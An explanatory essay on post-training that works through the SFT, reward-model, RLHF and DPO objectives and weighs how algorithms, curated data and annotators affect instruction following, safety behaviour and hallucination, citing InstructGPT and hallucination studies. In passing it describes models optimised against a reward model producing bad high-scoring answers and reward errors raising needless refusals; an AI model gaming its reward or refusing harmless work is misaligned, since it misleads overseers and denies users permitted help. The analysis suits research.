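# How much RLHF, data curation and expert annotation each contribute to steerability, safety behaviour and hallucination in language models

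## The training steps and the behaviours being explained

A large language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text and generates text by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Developers first train it to predict text from a very large collection, most of it from the web. The resulting base model contains a great deal of information but does not act as an assistant. A second phase, post-training, turns it into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, which answers questions, keeps to a requested format, refuses some requests and occasionally replies "I don't know".

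The best-known part of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the second model. Post-training also depends on data curation, which means choosing, filtering, mixing and rewriting the prompts and answers, and on the people who write and judge those answers. These people may be crowdworkers, trained generalists or experts with qualifications in the field. Chat models follow instructions better than base models, refuse more harmful requests and, on some measures, invent fewer facts. Developers usually change all three parts of post-training at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributes to these differences.

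### One prompt through the pipeline

The post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models complete the sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, stops after two sentences, which say that Bush was the president and that he served from January 20, 2001, to January 20, 2009. Both models name the right president, and the visible difference is in the form of the answer and where it ends.

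The first step towards that difference is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers wrap each prompt in markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, and they attach an example answer, called a demonstration. For the 2006 question somebody might write "George W. Bush was president of the United States in 2006." Training then raises the probability of that exact text. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the two methods, give the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

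$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ is its demonstration and $N$ is the number of pairs in the collection $\mathcal{D}$, so the formula is an average over the collection. The model's adjustable numbers are written $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability the model gives to the demonstration after its prompt. The loss is zero when that probability is 1, and it grows as the probability falls. As Lambert notes, this is the same loss as in the first phase, except that the words of the prompt no longer count towards it. The loss gives the model one target per prompt and no information about which other answers would be nearly as good and which would be terrible.

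Comparisons supply that information. Suppose the fine-tuned model produces two answers to the 2006 question. Answer A is "George W. Bush." Answer B is "George W. Bush, who held office from 2000 to 2008." B looks more complete, but its dates are wrong. A labeller who checks them will choose A, but one in a hurry may well choose B, and the next training steps use whichever choice is recorded.

From many such choices developers train a reward model, usually a language model whose output is a single number. The usual loss starts from the Bradley-Terry model of preference, in which each item has a hidden strength $p$ and a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If one writes each strength as $e^{r}$ and divides through, the probability depends only on the difference between two scores. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

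$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the set of comparisons $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}$, $x$ the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, $r_\phi$ the score from a reward model with adjustable numbers $\phi$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ a curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. A lead of two points for the chosen answer gives 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so a score has no absolute meaning: a comparison between two false answers still has a winner.

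In the reinforcement learning step the model writes its own answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, in early RLHF usually PPO (proximal policy optimisation), makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{prompts}},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

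The first term is the average score of the model's own answers. In the second, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, normally the SFT model, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over those answers. An answer that is ten times as likely under the new model as under the old one adds about $2.3\beta$ to the penalty, so a larger $\beta$ means less change. Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and enough optimisation against it will produce bad answers that score well. No term in the objective measures whether an answer is true, so if hurried labellers kept choosing answers like B, PPO will make the model give more date ranges, whether or not they are correct.

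The objective has an exact solution, which direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses to train on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that, in practice, PPO learns from answers the current model has just produced, while DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. They also note that people often call this whole stage RLHF, even when it lacks human feedback, reinforcement learning or, as with DPO on labels from another model, both.

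Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a later addition, replaces the reward model with an automatic check. For the 2006 question, a program could look for the string "George W. Bush" and return 1 or 0. Answers A and B would both pass, because the program would not catch the wrong dates. The method suits mathematics and code, where checking the final answer or running a test can verify most of what matters.

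Developers do not always follow this order. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that Lambert uses as a standard case, went through a first round of SFT, a long run of RLVR, a second round of SFT on about 800,000 samples, and then more reinforcement learning. The developers filtered most of those samples from the output of the model they had already trained with reinforcement learning. The developers of several 2026 models go further by training specialists, nine in the case of Kimi K3, and distilling them into one final model. In such pipelines, the name of a stage is a poor guide to what caused its effects. When the demonstrations come from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, SFT passes on some of the effects of that training.

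### Where the three sources sit

RLHF, data curation and annotation play different roles in these formulas. RLHF is the procedure of fitting $r_\phi$ and then maximising the last objective. Curation determines what is in $\mathcal{D}$, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}$ and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{prompts}}$. Annotators write many of the $y$'s and decide which answer gets the subscript $c$ and which gets $r$. RLHF can't be tested in isolation from data and labels, because $r_\phi$ is fitted to the comparisons and the answers it scores are responses to the prompts. Comparing the contributions of RLHF and data therefore requires specifying which data the RLHF used.

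*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), whose method became a model for later work, shows how reinforcement learning depends on human annotation and data curation. The team turned OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The 31,000 prompts in the reinforcement learning step (PPO) had no human labels, but every score came from a reward model trained on human rankings. The team also made a curation decision within this step by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the PPO updates to recover performance lost on public benchmarks.

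Experts can contribute at several points in training. A pharmacist can write a demonstration about a drug interaction or choose between two of the model's answers. She can also write grading criteria (a rubric) that another model applies to thousands of answers, or the reference answer that a program uses to check the model's output in RLVR. Expert annotation and RLHF can therefore each be used without the other. Ivison and colleagues note that rankings may come from people, from other models, or from votes on web posts.

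Jiang and colleagues write of expert-written demonstrations and of imitating an expert, but in machine learning "expert" can mean whoever produced the target text. The labellers for InstructGPT were trained generalists, about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI. OpenAI screened them for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful output.

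Figures from Ouyang and colleagues and from Lambert for two well-documented training recipes show that the amounts and sources of the material have changed considerably since then.

| Step | InstructGPT (2022) | Tülu 3 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | about 13,000 prompts, answers by labellers | about 1 million examples, mostly from other models |
| Comparisons | 33,000 prompts, 4 to 9 answers each, ranked by labellers | about 1 million pairs |
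| Last step | PPO against a reward model, 31,000 prompts | RLVR, about 10,000 prompts |

Anyone who tests these two models against each other and credits the difference to the change of algorithm has ignored the first two rows.

### The outcomes and how researchers score them

Steerability covers two abilities, constraint following and perspective steering. Constraint following means obeying explicit instructions on content, format or length. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers mark whether an answer met a constraint such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less." The benchmark IFEval uses a program instead of labellers to check such instructions. Perspective steering means adopting a requested viewpoint or style that is not the model's default. A simple example is a system prompt (standing instructions at the head of a conversation) that tells the model to talk like a pirate. A more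 important example is a request to argue as a rural conservative would. A simple program cannot score perspective steering, so a person or a second model has to judge whether the answer fits the request, or researchers can compare the model's answers with the real group's survey answers. A model can have one ability without the other. For example, it might always write the requested number of paragraphs but give the same moderate opinion for every viewpoint.

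Safety behaviour also needs two measures, the rate of harmful answers and the rate of needless refusals, because a model that refuses everything gives no harmful answers. For harmful answers, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), uses a metric called not_unsafe, which checks that an answer contains nothing that OpenAI's policy disallows. "Safe" in such a table therefore means "within this developer's policy". OpenAI built the test from hard cases, so the error rates do not describe ordinary traffic. The rate of needless refusals is the share of harmless requests that the model turns down. To measure it, XSTest, one of the safety benchmarks that Ivison and colleagues use, includes harmless questions in alarming wording.

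The criteria labellers are told to use also matter. Ouyang and colleagues stopped asking labellers whether an output was "potentially harmful", because answering required them to speculate about how someone would use it. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the output contained violent content. They also told labellers to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different ranking from the one used to judge the finished model.

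A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. It is closed-domain when it contradicts or adds to a text that the user supplied. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, but the model answers 1998. Although 1998 is correct, the answer is still a hallucination because the task was to report the text. A hallucination is open-domain when there is no supplied text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

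Papers define and measure hallucination differently, so two that report a fall in it may be measuring different things. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, separates hallucination from factuality and tests open-ended answers against the model's training data, so an outdated fact that was in the training data would not count as a hallucination. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that even a simple test, using short questions with reference answers, can mark a correct answer wrong because the list of accepted wordings is incomplete.

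Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a weather forecaster. When the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain about 70% of the time. To measure calibration, researchers group answers by the probability the model gave them, compare that probability with the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps. A model can be perfectly calibrated without knowing the answers, for example if it gives each of four options a 25% probability and is right a quarter of the time. Users worry about confident errors, which are wrong answers that the model gave a high probability.

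A model that can tell when it is uncertain may still guess instead of abstaining (answering "I don't know"). Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they sampled grade answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. Under that rule, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and a penalty of $k$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then has an expected score of $p - k(1-p)$ if it answers, which is above zero only when $p > k/(k+1)$. This threshold is 0 when $k=0$ and 80% when $k=4$. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before they answer, uses $k=4$ but does not tell the systems about the penalty, so it measures their default caution. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the threshold in the prompt,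 which means the test also measures how well a model follows a constraint.

A model can make fewer false statements by abstaining more often, without learning any new facts, which complicates every claim about a reduction in false statements. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Its developers then train it to say "I don't know" on the 40 questions where its confidence is lowest, of which it would have got 10 right and 30 wrong. It now gives 50 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so its false statements have fallen by three quarters.

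OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports a similar pattern in real results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. There, o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Errors fell by almost two thirds, while right answers fell slightly. Among the questions each model attempted, the share of wrong answers fell from 76% to 54%, so the newer model answered fewer questions and was also more selective about which ones it answered. All three numbers still matter when scoring includes a penalty, because with $k=4$ both models score far below zero and a model that always said "I don't know" would beat them.

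### What counts as a contribution

The contribution of an ingredient is the change in an outcome when that ingredient changes and the rest stay fixed. If $Y(a,d,h)$ is an outcome, such as the rate of needless refusals, under algorithm $a$, data selection $d$ and annotators $h$, then the contribution of using PPO instead of DPO is $Y(\text{PPO},d,h)-Y(\text{DPO},d,h)$. Ivison and colleagues measured such differences by training the same fine-tuned model with each algorithm on the same comparisons. Across five datasets, PPO scored on average 2.3 points higher than DPO on safety and 2.5 points lower on truthfulness.

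Under this definition, an estimate of RLHF's effect must specify the baseline. The difference between RLHF and DPO trained on the same preference comparisons isolates the effect of the reward model and the fresh answers. If the baseline is a model that stopped after SFT, the difference also includes the effect of the preference comparisons, which are data and annotation.

Some ingredients are also easier than others to vary while holding the rest fixed. PPO trains on answers the model writes during training, so two runs can share prompts and comparisons but not answers. A second group of annotators can rank the same pairs, which changes only the labels. But if the second group writes demonstrations, the text changes too, so curation and annotation both change. Each ingredient's contribution may also depend on the settings of the others.

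A comparison between a chat model and its base model measures the combined effect of many changes. InstructGPT differs from GPT-3 in the demonstrations, the rankings, the labellers, the reward model and PPO. Ouyang and colleagues report a closed-domain hallucination rate of 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT, but this comparison can't show how much each change contributed to the 20-point drop.

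Part of the gap between a base model and a fine-tuned one may come from how the base model is prompted. A base model continues text, so a bare question puts it at a disadvantage that has little to do with its abilities. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues added a few worked examples to the start of GPT-3's prompt, leaving the model itself unchanged, the figure dropped to 71%.

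## What theory says demonstrations, rewards and labels can change

The training objective for each part of post-training determines how a perfectly trained model would behave, which limits what that part can do. Real training is imperfect, so these limits are predictions that experiments need to test.

### Rewards reweight the answers a model already gives

Take the RLHF objective for a single prompt $x$, and suppose the model is free to give each possible answer any probability. The objective then has an exact solution:

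$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the formula for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Training cannot change the first term, and the second is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so no policy does better than $\pi^*$. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses the same result, but its β is the inverse of the one here, so a larger β in that paper means more change.

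For any two answers A and B, $Z$ cancels and only the odds remain:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\times \exp\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the starting model gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, so the odds of A are 1.5, and the reward model scores A one point higher. With a penalty strength of β = 1, training multiplies the odds by 2.7, to about 4.1, and the model gives A 80% of the time. With the same labels but a weaker penalty of β = 0.25, training multiplies the odds by about 55, and the model gives A 98.8% of the time.

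In this formula, the starting odds come from the pretraining text and the demonstrations, the reward gap comes from the labels, and β is part of the RLHF procedure. Because the gap is divided by β, better labels have more effect when the developer optimises harder by using a smaller β. Any estimate of how much the labels contributed must therefore also give β. For example, labels that widen the gap from 0.5 to 1 multiply the odds by 1.6 at β = 1 and by 7.4 at β = 0.25.

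The reward multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so it cannot add a fact that the model has no chance of stating. Language models almost never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so sampling is the tighter limit. In theory, a reward gap of 3.5 at β = 0.25 raises a one-in-a-million answer to about 55%. But PPO learns only from answers the model produces, and the model would have a 3% chance of producing that answer in 31,000 attempts at the prompt. InstructGPT's whole PPO step had 31,000 prompts in total. A comparison between two of the model's own answers also supplies at most one bit of information, while picking one birthday out of 365 takes 8.5 bits. A demonstration can state the date directly. Dierking and colleagues note that the ideal result of SFT gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 1, whatever its probability was before.

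However, much of what users notice in a chat model requires no new facts. A model that refuses a dangerous request 5% of the time can already refuse. If refusing scores two points more than complying, training at β = 0.25 raises the refusal rate to 99.4%. The same arithmetic applies to the reward model's mistakes. If it scores refusal half a point higher than complying on a harmless question, perhaps because the question sounds alarming, needless refusals rise from 5% to 28%.

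Under this formula, training can also reduce diversity. Two answers with equal scores keep their relative odds at any β, but reward models rarely give exact ties, even to equally good answers. If one of two equally good poems scores 0.1 higher because it is longer, training at β = 0.02 multiplies its odds relative to the other by about 150. As β approaches zero, so does the probability of every answer except the highest-scoring one.

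Small majorities among annotators grow in the same way. Suppose 55% of them prefer A to B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is log(55/45), or 0.20, and a language model that starts from even odds ends at the annotators' odds raised to the power 1/β. It then gives A 55% of the time at β = 1, 69% at β = 0.25 and 88% at β = 0.1. SFT does not amplify the majority, because if 55% of the demonstrations for a prompt contain A, the loss is smallest when the model also gives A 55% of the time.

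A different objective could keep the reward and avoid this collapse. Dierking and colleagues add a second penalty, for departing from a mix of perspectives that the developer chooses. If the target is an even mix, this penalty has a weight of 1, and the best answer on one side scores one point more than the best on the other, then the favoured side's share levels off at 73% as β approaches zero, instead of rising towards 100%.

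The derivation treats every prompt separately, which no neural network does. A request to argue as a rural conservative is a different prompt from the neutral question, with its own starting odds and scores, so the formula doesn't imply that training on the neutral question will damage the answer to the request. Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided training does damage it, so the explanation has to include how training on some prompts affects answers to others. The formula also assumes that training reaches the optimum. DPO and PPO have the same optimum in theory, so the differences that Ivison and colleagues measured between them must come from ways that practice departs from this theory.

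### Demonstrations of facts the model does not know

Demonstrations can supply new facts, which comparisons can hardly do. But John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and an author of the PPO algorithm, argued in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023 that even good demonstrations can cause hallucination. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, had made the same point in December 2021, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg included it in a 2023 note on why reinforcement learning helps language models.

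Suppose a prompt asks for the birthday of an obscure chemist. The labeller looks it up and writes "7 March", a date that appears nowhere in the model's pretraining text. SFT then raises the probability of that answer, which it can do both by storing the date and by making the model more likely to answer any birthday question with a specific date. That tendency carries over to other obscure chemists whose birthdays the model hasn't stored, so it invents dates for them.

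The right demonstration depends on which facts the model has learned, and labellers cannot see that. Telling them to write "I don't know" more often therefore doesn't solve the problem. If the model has learned a date, for example, that demonstration would train it not to give the date.

When training rewards the model's own answers, nobody has to know in advance which questions it can answer from memory. Almost all the birthdays it invents are wrong and score badly, while most of those it recalls are right. If "I don't know" scores somewhere between a right answer and a wrong one, the best strategy is to abstain on questions where the model would otherwise invent an answer.

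Goldberg's note gives two more reasons to expect reinforcement learning to add something to SFT. SFT penalises a good answer if it differs from the demonstration, and it shows the model only what to write, never what to avoid. Both reasons apply to all answers, whereas the knowledge mismatch applies only to factual ones.

The argument needs several premises, and experiments have to test each of them:

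- Demonstrations of unknown facts must cause guessing on other questions. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found that the damage from such training depended on how closely invented place names resembled real ones, which is hard to explain as a mere habit of answering, though they measured the loss of known facts and not guessing about unknown ones.
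- The model must carry some usable signal of whether it knows an answer. Schulman believed that models do, and without such a signal a reward could only make the model abstain more often across the board.
- The reward must track the truth. A reward model trained on comparisons in which "I don't know" never beats a wrong answer has no reason to score it higher.
- Demonstrations must be unable to do the same job.

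The last premise is the most doubtful, because developers can find out roughly what a model knows before they write the demonstrations. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a baseline that samples 256 answers to each training question, changes the target to "I don't know" if none is correct, and then runs ordinary SFT. If that works as well as reinforcement learning, the fault Schulman identified lies in how the data is selected, not in SFT itself, and the credit for fixing it would belong to curation.

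### When abstaining pays

Kalai and colleagues analyse the errors a base model makes before any post-training. They show that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Any text generator can serve as a classifier that counts a statement as valid when the generator assigns it a probability above some threshold. If this classifier often fails on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors, the generator must produce errors too, at a rate of roughly twice the classifier's error rate or more.

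For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, this implies a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in the text is true.

The bound applies to models whose probabilities match the statistics of their training text, as pretraining aims to achieve, but not to all language models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed set of questions from a database, used a calculator for arithmetic, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. So post-training could remove these errors, and Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation of why it often doesn't.

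Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. A wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, so even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answers.

Their penalty for errors changes this, and a developer can work backwards from the confidence threshold $t$ that a model should apply. The penalty to charge is $k=t/(1-t)$ points, with abstentions still at zero. For a model that is right with probability $p$, the expected score for answering is then

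$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p>t$. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9. (For 75% the preprint gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) Some school examinations have long worked this way, among them India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

The algebra is sound, but it describes tests, and applying it to training needs more support. Kalai and colleagues say only that optimising models for such benchmarks "may" foster hallucinations, and their derivation does not estimate the size of the effect. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, makes the same case about accuracy-based evaluation. In RLVR, the grading rule affects training directly because it is the reward,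 and a three-valued reward like that of Wei and colleagues separates abstentions from errors where a two-valued one does not. In RLHF, the effect is less direct because it depends on whether annotators rank "I don't know" below a wrong answer.

Even when the reward penalizes wrong answers by the right amount, the KL penalty keeps the model from switching sharply between abstaining and answering at the confidence threshold. For example, if the threshold is 80% and the model would get 70% of a group of questions right but cannot tell them apart, answering has an expected score of −0.5, so it should abstain on all of them. But if SFT has left the model answering 99% of such questions, the optimal policy at β = 0.25 still answers 93% of them, and only a much smaller β, such as 0.05, reduces this to below 1%. The abstentions in the demonstration data therefore matter even when most of the training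 signal comes from a reward.

Published objections concentrate on $p$. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that Chow proposed the scoring rule long ago, and that a model with uncalibrated confidence isn't really abstaining below the threshold, however often it abstains. This is a serious problem in practice. The model in *CalibraRL* (2026), which answers from retrieved documents, had an average gap of 0.318 between confidence and accuracy, and many of its wrong answers came with a confidence above 0.8. If a model is 90% confident on questions that it gets right only 60% of the time, it will answer them under an 80% threshold and lose a point per question on average. Training such a model has to correct its confidence as well as apply a penalty.

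A fixed penalty for wrong answers in training also fixes one confidence threshold for answering, whoever the user is. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) derives this for RLVR. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, which is too low for a question about drug doses and needlessly high for a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the prompt, which works only if models change their behaviour in response. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) sets up a harder test of the same ability, in which the prompt gives the penalty and the model has to work out the threshold.

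The threshold rule is a good guide to short factual questions, but it fits long answers badly and is only a rough guide to most of what people ask a chat model to write. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that replacing one claim in a longer answer with "I don't know" often makes the text incoherent, and proposes highlighting the doubtful claim for the user instead. Kalai and colleagues also concede that their framework counts a biography with one false date as an error just like a biography with ten, and that it has no category for an answer that hedges or asks what the user meant.

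### Random and systematic label errors

In RLHF the reward comes from people's choices, and people make mistakes. The effect of these mistakes depends on whether they are random or biased.

If careful annotators would prefer a true answer to a false one 80% of the time, but 20% of the recorded choices are flipped at random, the true answer wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the comparisons. The inferred reward gap between the two answers then falls from log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. The true answer still gets the higher reward, as it would at any flip rate below 50%.

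Random labeling errors distort the clearest cases most. If every careful annotator preferred a safe answer to a dangerous one, the true reward gap between them would have no upper limit. With 20% of the labels flipped, the safe answer wins only 80% of the comparisons and the gap is 1.39. The reward model would then score the dangerous answer no lower than one that a fifth of careful annotators had actually preferred.

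Developers can reduce random errors by collecting more labels. If each annotator independently picks the wrong answer 20% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong about 10% of the time and a vote of five about 6%. A developer who knows the flip rate can also correct for it. Flipping 20% of labels at random turns a true rate of 80% into an observed 68%, and (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6 recovers the 80%.

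It is harder to tell random error from honest disagreement. If 45% of choices go against the majority, the cause could be careless annotators or a real minority view, and the effect on the reward model is the same. Dierking and colleagues even simulate disagreement by flipping labels at random. Removing "noise" from labels on questions of value can therefore erase a minority view.

Systematic error is worse than random error. If 60% of annotators prefer a fluent, specific false answer to a hedged true one, the reward gap between the true and false answers is log(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, so training makes the false answer more likely. Collecting more labels only makes the mistake look more certain, because a majority vote picks the false answer 65% of the time with three annotators and 68% with five.

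Optimising harder has opposite effects in the two cases. The table gives the probability of the true answer after ideal training from even odds.

| Recorded choices | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for the true answer (no errors) | 1.39 | 80% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 68% for the true answer (20% random flips) | 0.75 | 68% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 40% for the true answer (systematic error) | −0.41 | 40% | 16% | 2% |

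With random errors, a smaller β almost makes up for the poor labels. With systematic errors it nearly eliminates the true answer.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) claims that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that reward models learn this preference. How often annotators do this is an empirical question, and the paper relies on earlier work for its claim about them. It also argues that using a language model as the judge makes the problem worse, so replacing annotators with AI feedback would not necessarily solve it.

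Expertise could matter most when labelers share a mistake, because more labels from the same people cannot reverse it. A careful generalist should do about as well as a specialist at counting paragraphs or judging whether an answer is in the voice of a pirate. But if most generalists find a false statement about a drug interaction convincing, a pharmacist's labels could change the sign of the reward gap. The pharmacist still has to check the claim and resist the more confident prose, and a generalist with an hour and a good reference book might reach the same verdict. An experiment that compares hurried generalists with unhurried experts would therefore attribute to expertise an effect that is partly due to time.

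If the knowledge-mismatch argument is right, the pharmacist's task matters too. If she writes demonstrations, she will include facts that the model lacks, and on Schulman's account this trains the model to invent facts about drugs. If she compares answers that the model has written, she can use the same knowledge to catch invented facts. Expert annotation could therefore increase hallucination when experts write demonstrations and reduce it when they compare answers, so an experiment that combines the two tasks might show no effect.

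## The same model tested before and after each training stage

In theory, demonstrations can teach a model new facts along with a habit of guessing, while a reward mostly changes how often the model gives answers it could already give. The most direct way to check this is to save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each stage of post-training and ask every checkpoint the same questions. Because all the checkpoints share a base model, a difference between two neighbouring ones must come from the training between them or from how researchers prompt and score them.

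### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3, the SFT model they made from it, and InstructGPT, which they trained further with PPO. The same pool of contractors wrote the demonstrations, ranked the outputs and did most of the judging. They rated GPT-3 with a bare prompt lowest, then GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt, then the SFT model, and InstructGPT highest. InstructGPT beat the largest SFT model in 73.4% of comparisons. Other labellers, who had not taken the screening test or produced any training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the contractors were not just rewarding their own tastes.

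The team also tested the effect of changing the data while keeping supervised training. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two public collections of language tasks written as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Against the SFT model trained on the contractors' demonstrations, the FLAN version won 29.8% of the time and the T0 version 26.8%. The contractors' data therefore gave about as large an advantage over the public data as PPO gave over SFT.

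That is good evidence for the importance of data, but the test favoured the contractors' demonstrations because its prompts came from OpenAI's customers, as did many of the prompts the contractors had answered. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customer use, while classification and question answering, which are common in public collections, made up only about 18%. The win rates are also somewhat inconsistent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate over SFT and SFT's 70.2% over FLAN imply that InstructGPT should beat the FLAN version 87% of the time, but it won 78% of the time in a direct comparison.

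The order changes for hallucination. The paper's headline comparison, between hallucination rates of 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT, leaves out the SFT model, but OpenAI's January 2022 post announcing InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, includes it.

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-domain hallucination (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
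| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| RealToxicityPrompts (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |

SFT removed about four fifths of the closed-domain hallucinations, and the next stage more than doubled what was left. The post's 17.2% doesn't match the paper's 21%, possibly because the paper's chart pools models of several sizes, but the rate rises after SFT with either figure. Nathan Lambert, author of a post-training textbook, reads the paper's chart the same way in *How RLHF actually works*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects.

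Hallucination may rise partly because of how people label and write training data. Lambert describes labellers reading two coherent answers of several paragraphs and choosing mostly on style, with fact-checking in only some projects. The contractors also had instructions to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and an answer that adds a plausible detail to the supplied text can look more helpful. The SFT model may also have written shorter answers, which leave less room for additions. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that answer length had a similar effect in their toxicity test, but they do not suggest this for hallucination.

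TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions, gives the opposite result. The score did not improve after SFT but doubled after PPO training with the reward model. This result needs some caution, because Ouyang and colleagues credit two of the test's creators with pointing out that its automatic scoring overstated the PPO models' gains. With human scoring, they call the gains over GPT-3 "small but significant", and their smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. Still, the stage that increased hallucination on one test improved truthfulness on the other, so InstructGPT can be cited as evidence both that RLHF reduces hallucination and that it increases it.

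The SFT column fits the knowledge-mismatch argument fairly well. In a closed-domain task the facts are in the prompt, so a demonstration can show the model how to stick to them without requiring it to recall anything. TruthfulQA supplies no text, and the demonstrations didn't help there. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) also found that the usual sequence of SFT and reinforcement learning often produces more false facts, and that training on new knowledge or unfamiliar text can encourage hallucination.

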